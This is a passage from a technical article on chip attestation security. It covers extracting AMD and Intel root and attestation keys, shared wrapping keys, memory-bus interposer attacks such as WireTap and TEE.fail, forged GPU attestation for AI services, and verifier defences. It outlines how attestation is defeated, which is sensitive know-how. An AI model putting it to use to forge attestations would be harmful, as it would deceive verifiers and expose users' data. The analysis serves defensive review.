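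The attack combines two weaknesses. The first, which Shen and Qin call MilanLaunchy, is a flaw in how the boot ROM decrypts firmware that lets attackers run their own code on AMD's security processor. The second is that AMD protected the seed's fuses against reading but not properly against writing. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to recover the seed using these weaknesses, tested the attack on EPYC 7413 processors, and published their code.

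Each extraction exposes only one chip, because each chip has its own secret. But the attacker can then forge that chip's attestations for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't written yet. Requiring the latest firmware therefore doesn't protect a verifier. AMD also cannot send the chip a new seed. Because the attack is cheap to repeat, an operator could extract the seed of every Milan server it runs.

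Shen and Qin reported the first weakness to AMD in January 2026 and the second on 8 April. AMD replied about the second on 29 April. According to the reply, which they reproduce in their appendix, an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket", because the attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed.

*MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, AMD's bulletin of 12 May 2026 on the first weakness, describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021. It states that the attack isn't possible on firmware from release MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. It does not mention the seed.

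As AMD says, the second step depends on the first, and a server is not open to MilanLaunchy while it runs recent firmware. However, the flaw is in the boot ROM, which AMD cannot change, and Shen and Qin report that this ROM does not prevent the reinstallation of older firmware. An operator who wants the seed can therefore go back to a vulnerable release. While the old firmware is running, the VCEK shows verifiers its version, as AMD intended, but once the operator has the seed, they can sign as if the server had the newest release.

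Shen and Qin propose remedies mostly for future chips. Hardware designers could add proper write protection to the fuses that contain the seed. AMD could also derive keys from the contents of the firmware, as DICE does, so that a malicious release labelled with version 255 would get useless keys. Deriving keys this way would block one of Shen and Qin's two methods, but not the one that recovers the seed itself. AMD could also no longer attest under older versions.

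For Milan chips already in use, AMD can still revoke certificates or stop issuing them for particular chips, but it would have to know which chips' seeds had leaked. Each VCEK certificate is valid for seven years, so a verifier must check the revocation list as well as the expiry date.

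## Shared keys that remain inside per-device designs

A chip with its own root secret may still depend on a secret shared by its whole generation. Makers often encrypt the unique values before burning them into fuses, so the chip needs a key to decrypt them. If that key comes from the circuit or the ROM, it is the same in every chip of that design. Software can also introduce a shared secret by storing the same value on many machines with different hardware keys.

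### Unique fuses under a common key

Intel encrypts fuses this way in its management engine, a small processor inside Intel's chips that runs its own firmware and has unrestricted access to the computer's memory. *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, a write-up by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, describes the arrangement.

1. A secure facility generates a separate set of secrets for each chip.
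2. The facility encrypts them with AES under the Fuse Encryption Key, which is the same for all chips of a generation.
3. The factory burns the encrypted values into the chip's fuses.
4. Each time the chip starts, the management engine's ROM code fetches the encrypted values, and the hardware decrypts them with its own copy of the common key.

The hardware computes the common key by mixing 384 bits from the circuit with 128 bits from the ROM, so two chips with the same circuit and ROM must get the same key. A reviewer can work this out from the list of inputs without extracting anything.

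The encryption protects the secrets on their way to the production line. It also protects them from someone who reads a chip's fuses under an electron microscope. Reading them this way destroys the chip, but if the secrets were unencrypted, the attacker could still use them to decrypt the chip's old data or impersonate it online.

### The management engine's key

Researchers at Positive Technologies obtained both layers from Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake, two generations of Intel's low-cost processors. They used vulnerabilities that Intel had already disclosed to access the encrypted fuse values, then used a hardware flaw in the management engine's key storage to extract the Fuse Encryption Key. Chips of the same generation share this key, so the researchers had to extract it only once per generation. They published both keys.

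An attacker who has the common key and one chip's encrypted fuses can compute that chip's storage root and its private key for EPID, an Intel attestation scheme. An update can't repair this. Intel derives many of the engine's working keys from the storage root and a security version number so that fixed firmware gets new keys, but an attacker who has the root can compute the keys for any version. AMD's Milan chips have the same problem when an attacker extracts a chip's seed.

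Positive Technologies concludes that the management engine is "completely compromised" on these older platforms. That is fair for a machine an attacker has had physical access to, but publishing the common key did not reveal the secrets of machines nobody had attacked. The researchers also warn that newer platforms have the same design flaw, though an attacker would first need a way to run code inside the management engine.

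### The SGX wrapping key

SGX, Intel's technology for protected programs, has its own common key. The management engine does not use it, and the Fuse Encryption Key does not decrypt SGX secrets.

| | Fuse Encryption Key | Global Wrapping Key |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the chip | Management engine | Main processor, for SGX |
| What it decrypts | The engine's storage root and EPID key | The SGX root provisioning and sealing keys |
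| Chips that share it | All chips of a generation | All chips made from the same mask |
| Public record | Researchers published the keys for Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake | A researcher claimed to have extracted it from a Gemini Lake chip |

Intel does not officially document the Global Wrapping Key, but academics have inferred its role from Intel's patents. According to their work, as cited in Lauverjat's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, it is a 128-bit AES key in the processor's circuitry that encrypts the two SGX root keys unique to each processor.

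On 26 August 2024, Mark Ermolov of Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted an SGX root provisioning key and that the root sealing key was also compromised. The processor he attacked was a cheap Celeron that Intel had discontinued years earlier, according to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*.

Intel (2024) replied three days later that the extracted key was still encrypted, that an attacker would have to break the encryption to use it, and that even then the key would apply only to the one system under attack. The vulnerabilities behind the extraction affected the Denverton, Apollo Lake, Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh platforms. Only the two Gemini Lake platforms support SGX. Intel added that the extraction did not affect TDX, its newer technology for protecting whole virtual machines.

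Lauverjat agreed that the encrypted keys were useless on their own and told users they did not need to act. But he pointed out that attestation on these processors now depended on keeping the wrapping key secret, and that many chips shared this key. He expected reading it from the silicon to be orders of magnitude harder than reading fuses, and thought a software flaw was the more realistic danger.

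On 31 March 2026, a researcher from Positive Technologies posted that he had obtained the wrapping key of one Gemini Lake machine. Intel (2026) quoted the post in a statement on 8 April but neither confirmed nor denied that the key was genuine. It did confirm that a Global Wrapping Key decrypts the device-specific SGX key.

Intel lists the Pentium Silver series and the Celeron J and N series, with processor identifiers 706A1 and 706A8, as potentially affected. It no longer provides baseline servicing for 706A1. The issue affects only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh systems that use SGX, and does not affect TDX.

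Both statements stress that the researchers had physical access to machines that lacked current security updates and the recommended write protection for flash memory. Intel tells computer makers to complete their end-of-manufacturing steps and turn on firmware version control. These measures protect a computer's owner from a thief, but they are less useful to a verifier who distrusts the owner, because a dishonest owner can look for a computer that its maker left unprotected.

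Intel also promised to update its attestation service to refer to a security advisory for the affected processors. It later announced that it had done this for 706A1 and described the changes as informational. A verifier who does not act on advisories may therefore keep accepting these processors.

TDX runs on later server processors, so an attack on Gemini Lake cannot directly affect it. But Intel did not explain in either statement how server processors encrypt their fuses. Buyers of those processors still have to ask whether they contain a common wrapping key, and how many chips share it.

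### What a leaked wrapping key exposes

The wrapping key opens no chip by itself. Suppose 1,000,000 chips share one, and an attacker has read the encrypted fuses of 300 of them. The number of chips whose root secrets the attacker knows is as follows:

| What the attacker has | Chips exposed |
|---|---|
| The wrapping key alone | 0 |
| The encrypted fuses of 300 chips | 0 |
| The wrapping key and the encrypted fuses of 300 chips | 300 |
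| The wrapping key and a factory list of all encrypted fuse values | 1,000,000 |

An attacker can obtain the encrypted fuses and the wrapping key in either order. Someone who recorded a chip's encrypted fuses in 2024 can keep them until the wrapping key leaks, then decrypt them without further access to the chip. Installing updates after the fuses have leaked therefore does not help.

The last row shows a risk at the factory. A maker that relies on encryption to protect root secrets in transit may treat the encrypted list as harmless and store it in ordinary production logs. Once the wrapping key leaks, that list is as sensitive as if it had never been encrypted.

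The shared key also changes the cost of an attack. Suppose reading one chip's encrypted fuses costs $50,000 and extracting a wrapping key costs $200,000. These figures are invented and exclude the cost of developing the methods.

| Wrapping key | Cost for one chip | Cost for 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Different in each chip | $250,000 | $250m |
| Shared by all chips | $250,000 | $50.2m |
| Shared, and already published | $50,000 | $50m |

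Extracting a shared wrapping key accounts for 80% of the cost of attacking the first chip but only 0.4% of the cost of attacking 1,000 chips. If a data sheet claims that an attacker must defeat two layers of protection, a reviewer should therefore ask whether the attacker must defeat both for every chip or only for the first.

### Caliptra's obfuscation key

Caliptra uses a 256-bit obfuscation key to unscramble its fuses. CHIPS Alliance allows this key to come from either a secret shared by a class of chips or a PUF that gives each chip its own key, but prefers the PUF.

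If the obfuscation key comes from a PUF, an attacker who has read a chip's fuses must also obtain that chip's key. If the key is a class secret, one extraction removes this second layer for the whole class, as with Intel's wrapping key. The random value that an owner adds after delivery does not restore the layer, because the chip scrambles that value too.

A class secret can leak before any chip is made. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* tells companies building Caliptra into their chips to set the obfuscation key ideally just before finalising the design, and to protect knowledge of the key unless a PUF supplies it. Setting the key late means that fewer engineers know it and fewer design files contain it. The key must still be in the final design data, so contractors and the foundry may also be able to leak it.

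The same document describes the 512-bit HMAC key that protects certificate requests at the factory. The company sets this key in the same way, and the specification does not offer a PUF as an alternative. The key is therefore probably the same in every chip of a design, so extracting it from one rejected die would defeat this protection for the whole product.

The documentation of Open Se Cura, another open-source chip project, describes scrambling the secret part of the fuse memory with a "global netlist constant". A netlist lists a chip's gates and connections, so a constant in it is the same in every copy of the design.

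### Finding the common inputs

To find a shared wrapping key, a reviewer has to look at how the chip recovers its root secret. Comparing public keys from a sample of chips will not reveal the shared key, because the public keys will all be different.

The reviewer can list every value the chip needs for this and check whether each would differ between two neighbouring chips on the same wafer. In Intel's management engine, the fuse contents differ, but the circuit and ROM values do not. In Caliptra, the obfuscation key differs if the chip maker chose a PUF, but not if it chose a class secret.

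One can also check for a shared decryption key by imagining one chip's encrypted fuse contents copied into a blank chip of the same design. If the second chip would start up with the first chip's identity, the key is shared. If a PUF supplies the key, the second chip would compute a different, useless value.

Documentation often hints at a shared key. A 2023 presentation on Caliptra at the chip conference Hot Chips mentions "class keys" that decrypt security-critical fuses. Words such as "scrambled", "wrapped" and "obfuscated" give a reviewer reason to ask where the chip gets the key to reverse the process. A vendor may accurately describe the fuse contents as unique and encrypted without mentioning that the chips share the encryption key.

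### One application secret on many machines

Secret Network is a blockchain that keeps the details of its transactions private. Any of its nodes may have to process any transaction, so they all need the same decryption keys. They derive these from a common value called the consensus seed, which each node keeps inside an enclave, a program protected by SGX. The processors have different root keys, but those keys all protect the same seed.

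In 2022, SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* reported extracting the seed from a computer with a known SGX vulnerability. The researchers had bought the computer and joined the network by following its ordinary instructions. The seed could decrypt every private transaction since the current chain began. They proved they had it by signing a message with a key derived from it, and say they then disposed of the main network's keys.

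Secret Network's developers stopped new nodes from joining on 4 October 2022, three days after the researchers contacted them. But the vulnerability had been public since 9 August. Anyone who had prepared even one vulnerable node in those eight weeks could use it to extract the seed later, without contacting the network again. The developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, which excludes attackers who deliberately avoided registering.

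The risk to a shared application secret grows with every node that joins. If each of 100 operators independently has a 1% chance of being able to extract the secret, the chance that at least one can is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. These numbers are invented, and real machines often share the same flaw, so the chances may not be independent. Still, the example shows why the strength of an average node is a poor guide to the safety of the secret.

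According to SGX.Fail, an attacker with the leaked seed could read transactions and contract data but could not generally steal money or alter the blockchain. Secret Network's developers began work on a way to change the seed, which would protect later transactions but could not make earlier ones private again.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues later obtained Secret Network's master key again from a single node by attacking the memory bus. They extracted the node's own Secret Network key from its enclave without needing the processor's attestation key, so revoking stolen attestation keys would not have prevented the attack. An auditor of an AI or cloud service should list the secrets that the service's software distributes as well as those in its chips.

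### Boot code and debug credentials

A maker can give every chip its own keys, and even its own wrapping key, but almost every design still shares boot code across chips. The first code a chip runs is in ROM, so all chips made from one set of masks have the same bugs in that code. The code need not be secret, but a flaw in it can help an attacker reach the unique secrets of many chips, as in the software extraction from AMD's Milan processors.

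*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes such a flaw, which their firm found when Microsoft hired it to review Caliptra. The ROM code could check a genuine firmware image and then run a malicious one if the chip around it interfered at the right moment. The developers had fixed this and the audit's other findings by 13 October 2023. A maker can correct ROM code this way only before manufacturing the chip.

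Shared boot code can also spread a flaw across companies. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists processors, graphics chips and solid-state drives as intended uses, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as the project's founding companies. If these companies all shared flawed ROM code, giving each its own obfuscation key would not remove the flaw.

Chip makers also need a way to examine chips that fail. If one credential unlocks debugging on every chip, anyone who steals it may be able to attack all of them. Positive Technologies describes an Intel debugging module that can run while the management engine's encrypted fuse values are still readable. The researchers call it a backdoor because Intel's engineers could use it to extract a customer's secrets. They have never seen the module, so their argument is about what the design permits, not whether Intel has used it this way.

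A chip can limit the damage from debug access by withholding its real secrets in debug mode. In debug mode, Intel's management engine gets a substitute key that does not work for attestation. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, debug mode clears the device secrets and substitutes fixed debug values. This protection depends on the switch between modes, which Positive Technologies defeated on Intel's Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake.

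Debug credentials can also leak from computer makers. Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, reports that a 2023 breach at MSI exposed an Intel platform key that unlocks a level of debugging. Binarly found the same key on devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs. A reviewer at any of those companies who counted only the company's own copies of the key would have missed MSI's copy.

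### The issuer's signing key

Every certified chip also depends on the issuer's signing key. Anyone who steals that key can certify invented chips without opening a real one. The secrets in the genuine chips are still safe, but a verifier can't tell those chips from the invented ones.

The issuer cannot keep this key offline, because each new chip needs a certificate. Caliptra's vendor therefore uses a hardware security module (HSM) connected to the production line. The HSM makes the key hard to copy, but an intruder who can send it requests may not need a copy. If the HSM signs 100 certificates a second, an intruder could obtain certificates for 360,000 false chips in one hour.

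Makers have failed to protect other signing keys. In 2025, Binarly found private keys for Intel Boot Guard in a firmware update package from the laptop maker Clevo, alongside user manuals and internal tools. Boot Guard checks the first firmware a computer runs. The Clevo keys sign firmware and cannot certify chips, but a chip maker could make the same mistake with an issuer's key.

Recovering from a stolen issuer key is harder than blocking one stolen chip key. Suppose an issuer has certified 1,000,000 genuine chips, and a thief has used the issuer's key to certify 500 false ones. Revoking the issuer's certificate blocks the false chips but also the genuine ones. Rejecting certificates dated after the theft doesn't work either, because the thief can backdate the false ones.

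To keep genuine chips in use, verifiers need a list of the chips' public keys that does not depend on the stolen signing key. The maker can build this list at the factory if it records each key separately from the signing system. Owners of Caliptra chips can also certify the chips' keys themselves, so they can still recognise their own hardware. An outside verifier who distrusts the owner would still need the maker's list.

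A maker can use ten issuer keys instead of one, each for 100,000 chips. If a thief steals one, revoking its certificate rejects only a tenth of the genuine chips. But until someone discovers the theft, the thief can certify as many false chips with that key as with a key for the whole fleet.

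## What an attacker can attest with one extracted key

An attacker who extracts one chip's attestation key can sign only as that chip, so the formula for independent keys gives one exposed chip. But many verifiers accept a valid signature from any genuine chip without checking which one signed, so the attacker can use that one key to deceive all of these verifiers any number of times.

### What the verifier agrees to accept

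Suppose a customer's software trusts a rented server if the certificate chain ends at the chip maker's root, the measurement is right and the nonce is fresh. Any genuine chip can pass these checks. An attacker buys one processor, extracts its key and copies the key to a laptop. The laptop can then sign a report with the customer's nonce and whatever measurement the customer expects. It can do the same for 10,000 other customers. The certificate identifies the same chip every time, but nobody compares the identifiers, so each customer will believe they have a protected server.

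A verifier can set a narrower rule, such as "accept only chip 7 for this task". An attacker would then need chip 7's key, and could use it to make false claims only about chip 7.

| Verifier's rule | What one extracted key makes possible |
|---|---|
| Accept any genuine chip | Any number of false machines |
| Accept any genuine chip, but only one machine per chip | One false machine at a time for each verifier |
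| Accept registered chips | False claims about that chip, if it is registered |
| Accept a registered chip for one task | False claims about that chip's work on that task |

The benefit of limiting the number of false machines depends on what the verifier does after accepting one. If the verifier counts how much computing took place, 10,000 false machines do far more harm than one. If it sends a secret to every machine that passes, the attacker needs only one false machine to get the secret.

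*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, makes a similar distinction. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area such as an SGX enclave or an SEV-SNP virtual machine.) Adding operators who run the same computation makes the result more reliable, because one honest operator is enough to reveal a wrong result, but each added operator who holds the same secret is another place where it can leak.

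### Three EPYC keys in 2019

Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, extracted the endorsement keys of three first-generation AMD EPYC processors, unchanging keys that AMD later replaced with the VCEK. They exploited a flaw in how AMD's security processor checked firmware signatures, which an attacker could do remotely on some motherboards. As proof, they signed the paper's title with the extracted keys, so anyone could check the signatures against AMD's certificates.

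A cloud provider with one such key, taken from any processor with SEV, could run a customer's virtual machine without any protection and still pass attestation. Buhren and colleagues point out that the provider might do this just to save money. A host can normally keep a single copy of memory pages that are identical across customers, but encryption makes those pages look different. A dishonest provider could charge extra for encryption, leave it off and save the memory.

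Another of their attacks deceives an AMD chip. When a provider moves a protected virtual machine to another server, the chip in the old server checks the new server's certificates, then sends it the keys that decrypt the machine's memory. An administrator with an extracted key can pose as the new server and receive those keys. Because the old server's chip will accept any genuine AMD processor as a destination if the customer's policy allows migration, one extracted key could expose data on other servers, even those whose firmware has no flaws and whose own keys have not been extracted.

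Attackers could still reinstall the vulnerable firmware after AMD had fixed it. AMD told the researchers that it could make processors reject the key used to sign that firmware, but they examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that it had done so. Rejecting that key would not have helped against keys that attackers had already extracted. The researchers gave AMD the three keys they had extracted so that it could revoke the keys' certificates, but a criminal would not have handed them over.

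### WireTap and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, researchers published two related attacks on Intel server processors, WireTap and TEE.fail. Both use an interposer, a small circuit between the processor and a memory module, to record encrypted memory traffic. The encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address gives the same ciphertext, and an observer can recognise repeated values. The researchers used these repetitions to recover signing keys.

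The WireTap figures come from The Hacker News (2025) and SecurityWeek. Most of the TEE.fail figures come from Chuang and colleagues, and the Ritual engineer gives the time for TEE.fail. The platforms are the ones Intel lists.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Intel platforms | Third-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, with DDR5 memory |
| Equipment | About $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
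| Time to obtain the key | Within 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Key obtained | The machine's SGX attestation key | The machine's provisioning certification key |
| Systems deceived | Phala, Secret, Crust and IntegriTEE | BuilderNet, Automata, Phala's dstack and NVIDIA's GPU attestation |

The systems in the WireTap column are blockchain networks whose nodes run in SGX enclaves. On Phala and Secret, the researchers used forged attestations to obtain the keys that encrypt contract data. According to SecurityWeek, they could then decrypt that data across the whole network. On Secret, they again obtained the seed that its nodes share, this time on a test network. One machine's key was enough because both networks gave their shared secrets to any machine that seemed genuine.

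TEE.fail extracts a key higher in Intel's hierarchy, the provisioning certification key. Each processor has its own, which Intel certifies. The processor uses it to sign an attestation key, which signs the individual attestations, called quotes. With the provisioning certification key from a machine with Intel's highest trust status, UpToDate, Chuang and colleagues could sign attestation keys they had made themselves, then forge quotes for both SGX and TDX.

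The Ritual engineer reports that one forged quote with nonsense in place of the measurements still passed verification as UpToDate. A verifier that compares measurements would have rejected that quote, but an attacker can just as easily fill in the expected values. UpToDate means that the platform has Intel's latest security updates, but it doesn't indicate whether anyone else has the platform's key.

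BuilderNet, a group of operators who assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum, uses TDX to stop its operators from exploiting the transactions they handle. It processes millions of dollars in value each month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could use a single forged attestation to obtain BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without being noticed. They tested this on an instance that was not in production.

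The result was narrower on AMD's Zen 5 processors, where the researchers extracted signing keys from software running inside a confidential virtual machine. Those keys belonged to the software, so the attack exposed one customer's secrets but did not let the researchers forge AMD attestations.

Earlier work had put the cost of such a memory set-up at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. That figure excludes a server and the researchers' time, so it understates F, the one-time cost of developing an attack. But if a verifier accepts any genuine chip, an attacker only has to pay for one extraction to make as many false claims as they want.

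### How Intel and AMD responded

Intel responded that its earlier position had not changed and that physical attacks of this type were out of scope. It had also indicated that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope.

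This position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's guards and locked doors, because an attacker who has to bring in an interposer, install it on a running server and leave would probably be noticed. But BuilderNet uses TDX so that it doesn't have to trust its operators, and many blockchain networks let anyone join from any building. The makers have excluded the attacker who matters most to these networks, an operator with physical access to the machine.

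Replacing keys also wouldn't fix the weakness, because an attacker who still had the processor could extract any new key Intel certified for it in the same way. Chuang and colleagues trace the problem to Intel's decision to support more protected memory. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers did not use deterministic encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, while the server version supports a terabyte. The researchers think that combining the older protection with the larger capacity will need further research.

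### A GPU report borrowed from another computer

An AI service that runs on protected hardware needs two attestations, one for the virtual machine and one for the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual combination, in which the verifier checks a TDX quote and a report signed by the NVIDIA GPU, and encryption protects the connection between the CPU and GPU. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks both attestations in one workflow for NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs. A draft submitted to the IETF defines a format for the combined result on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

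Chuang and colleagues passed this double check without extracting any key from a GPU. They obtained a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it with a forged TDX quote. They demonstrated this on a front end for a language model and on a tool for hosting programming notebooks, both of which ran without protection. A user would have received proof of a genuine GPU in its protected mode while their data was somewhere else.

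A nonce does not prevent this. An attacker with access to the other computer, for instance by renting it, can pass the verifier's nonce to its GPU and get a fresh report. The GPU's signature is genuine and its report is accurate, but nothing in the report shows that the GPU is connected to the machine described in the TDX quote.

One way to connect the reports is to put one inside the other. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that places the GPU report in the user-data field of the TDX quote, along with information about the node. The Intel processor's signature then covers both, so a dishonest host can't swap the GPU report after the quote is signed. However, an attacker who can forge the quote can put any GPU report in it.

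A verifier can detect a borrowed report only if the report identifies the processor the GPU is attached to. The GPU would have to make that processor prove its identity with its own key and include the identity in the signed report. The verifier could then compare it with the processor in the TDX quote. In the attack by Chuang and colleagues, the two would have differed. Including a value chosen by the virtual machine, such as a hash of its public key, would not be enough, because an attacker who rents the other computer can run their own virtual machine there and have it supply the same value that appears in the forged quote.

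Binding the reports in this way would not protect the data if the attacker held the processor's key. The attacker could connect a real GPU to an unprotected machine and use the extracted key to make the machine appear genuine to the GPU. The reports would match, and the attacker could read prompts and model weights before they reached the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's GPU protection, explains that this protection inherits its assumptions from technologies like TDX, and that the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. Binding would still force the attacker to supply a real GPU for each false claim, which would help a verifier count GPUs.

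Attested claims about AI models have the same weakness. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes attesting properties of large generative models using TDX and H100 GPUs. Its threat model includes an attacker who tries to learn the signing key, but excludes memory interposers and physically swapped GPUs. An operator who wanted to lie about its own model could use either, so a verifier who distrusts the operator cannot rely on this design alone.

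### Signatures that hide the chip

A verifier can block an extracted key only if it can recognise that key's signatures. Some makers prevent this because a signature that identifies a laptop or phone also lets websites and applications track its owner.

Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) solved the tracking problem with group signatures. Each chip in a group has its own private key, but verifiers check all the signatures with one group public key, so they learn that some member of the group signed but not which one. If a group has 1,000,000 chips, 10,000 false attestations signed with one extracted key look just like attestations from 10,000 different chips.

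EPID includes ways to exclude a bad member, which depend on what the issuer knows:

- If the extracted private key becomes public, the issuer can put it on a list. Verifiers can then test whether a signature came from that key.
- If the key is still unknown but the issuer has identified a false signature, it can list the signature. Every chip must then prove, when it signs, that it did not produce the listed one.
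- If the issuer knows only that some member's key has leaked, it can reject the whole group or keep accepting the attacker.

EPID also has a linkable mode, in which a verifier can tell that two signatures came from the same chip without learning which chip it was. This lets the verifier count chips but reduces privacy somewhat.

The Foreshadow attack of 2018 extracted EPID keys from SGX processors. Its discoverers pointed out that one compromised machine could undermine trust in all the others, because nobody could link a signature to its signer. Intel issued updates, but in 2020 *CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues) recovered EPID keys in debug mode from a fully updated processor that was supposed to resist earlier attacks. The enclave being read did not have to be running. *SGAxe*, a follow-up that year by some of the same researchers, extracted production keys and used them to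 forge attestations that Intel's service accepted.

These attacks used software, so an attacker could carry them out privately on a machine they had bought. Intel closed its EPID attestation service for SGX in April 2025. Intel's current scheme for servers gives each processor an individually certified key, the kind that TEE.fail extracted. Verifiers can therefore recognise and block such a key if they learn it has leaked.

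### Batch keys in login devices and phones

A simpler way to hide which device signed is to put the same attestation key in many devices. The FIDO Alliance develops standards for logging in without a password, using an authenticator such as a small USB device. An authenticator can attest its make and model when someone registers it with a website. One of FIDO's protocols requires at least 100,000 authenticators to share an attestation key. In WebAuthn, the corresponding web standard, this number is guidance, and makers should also keep each batch that shares a key small enough to limit the harm if the key leaks.

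Android's compatibility rules similarly allow a phone maker to use one attestation key for all units of a product if it makes fewer than 100,000, and a new key for each further 100,000 units. If a maker does this for a line of 1,000,000 phones, one extracted key exposes a tenth of them. The attacker can sign as any phone that shares the key, and a verifier that blocks the key also rejects up to 99,999 honest phones.

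The table compares how many honest devices a verifier must reject to stop one extracted key, for batches of 100,000 and an EPID group of 1,000,000.

| Kind of key and what the issuer knows | Honest devices rejected |
|---|---|
| Individually certified key, known to have leaked | 0 |
| Batch key, known to have leaked | 99,999 |
| EPID key, and the key itself is public | 0 |
| EPID key, and only a false signature is known | 0 |
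| EPID key, and only the group is known | 999,999 |

In general, the less a signature reveals about which chip made it, the harder it is to isolate a leaked key. EPID improves on batch keys because the issuer can exclude one member without knowing which chip it was. To do this, however, the issuer needs the leaked key or a signature it knows to be false, and a careful attacker may never reveal either.

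Google moved Android away from batch keys by separating the party that identifies a phone from the parties that check its attestations. The factory records each phone's public key instead of loading a shared private key. The phone later generates its own attestation keys and requests short-lived certificates for them from Google's server. The phone uses different attestation keys for different applications, so two applications cannot compare keys to recognise the same phone. This system was optional in Android 12 and became compulsory with Android 13.

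If someone extracts a phone's secrets, Google can stop issuing certificates to that phone, and the existing ones soon expire. Until Google notices the extraction, though, the attacker can keep requesting certificates in the phone's name. The other 99,999 phones are unaffected. This scheme requires phones to contact a server regularly and users to trust Google not to track them.

### Challenges and counters

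A fresh nonce stops replays, but an attacker with the key can sign the nonce as easily as the chip can. Sending challenges more often doesn't help either, since the attacker's computer can answer every one.

A counter can help the verifier detect a copied key. The chip adds one to the counter each time it signs and includes the new value in the attestation. If a chip and a copy of its key are both in use, their counters eventually conflict, because neither includes the other's signatures. WebAuthn uses such a counter to help websites detect copied login keys. The verifier can also look for duplicates without a counter, such as the same chip appearing to be in Frankfurt and Singapore at once.

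Both methods need the real chip to keep signing. Compare a key secretly copied from an honest owner's server with one that an attacker has extracted from their own chip:

```
Honest owner's chip stays in use           Attacker's own chip is switched off

09:00  chip signs, counter 41              09:00  copy signs, counter 41
09:20  copy signs, counter 42              10:00  copy signs, counter 42
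10:00  chip signs, counter 42  CONFLICT    11:00  copy signs, counter 43
```

On the left, the verifier receives counter 42 twice and can detect a problem, but it can't tell which signature came from the chip. On the right, the record is exactly what an honest chip would produce, because the real chip is in a drawer or was destroyed during the extraction and will never send a conflicting signature. Duplicate detection therefore protects honest owners whose keys are stolen, but verifiers can't rely on it to catch an owner who extracts the key from their own chip.

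Duplicate detection can still stop an attacker from using one key for two machines at the same time, but only among verifiers that compare records. If ten verifiers keep separate logs, the attacker can present the same key to all ten and appear to each to have one machine. Verifiers also cannot detect duplicates when signatures hide which chip produced them, as EPID signatures do in their unlinkable mode.

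### Rate limits

A rate limit caps what a verifier will believe about one chip in a given time. Suppose a service pays $2 for each hour of protected computing and accepts any genuine chip. An attacker who uses one key to claim 10,000 machines can collect $480,000 a day. If the service credits each chip with at most 24 hours a day, the same key earns $48. If the attacker spent $5,000 on a processor and its extraction, they would need 105 days to recover the money. (The prices are invented.)

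If each key can attest only one machine, an attacker who wants to claim 1,000 machines needs 1,000 keys, so the cost of extraction per chip matters again. A cheap software attack would undo much of this protection.

Rate limits help much less when the verifier gives out secrets. An attacker running a false node, for example, needed to obtain Secret Network's seed only once. A service can instead give each machine a secret that opens only that machine's share of the data, so one forged attestation does not expose all the data.

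### Registration and control of the hardware

A verifier that accepts only registered chips can ignore a key extracted from a processor the attacker bought. Chuang and colleagues recommend a strict version, in which users approve individual processors known to be in physically secure places. The attacker then has to extract a key from an approved processor or get their own processor approved.

The value of a register depends on how chips enter it. If owners can add any chip that produces a valid attestation, an attacker can register the chip whose key they extracted. Someone has to check where the chip is and who controls it, and a standard TDX quote does not include either fact. The Ritual engineer notes that a quote from a TDX virtual machine in Google's cloud looks the same as one from a home laboratory running the firmware that Google publishes.

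Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement to fill this gap. A server's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, and the verifier checks that the processor identifier in the statement matches the one in the quote. A factory reset gives the processor a new identifier, so old endorsements stop working. When the engineer wrote, the tools were not yet available, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

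An alliance called Proof of Cloud uses human witnesses to confirm that specific hardware is under a specific provider's control. This method does not depend on the operator's own signature, but it is slow because witnesses must check processors one by one. The alliance also plans a verification level that links the hardware's identity to a separate security chip.

According to the engineer, every blockchain network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already required more than a genuine chip for admission or added such a requirement. Secret Network lets machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud join without manual approval, because Azure signs a statement that they are in its data centres. Other machines need a place on an approved list or a vote by the network.

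These endorsements work only if the verifier trusts the operator. Microsoft's signature, for example, is useful to a customer worried about an impostor outside Microsoft's data centres. If the verifier suspects the operator, the operator's statement that its processors are safe is worthless, because the operator can sign it and then attach an interposer. That verifier needs someone independent of the operator to register the chips and to check them again after registration.

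## Choosing and checking a key hierarchy for AI accelerators

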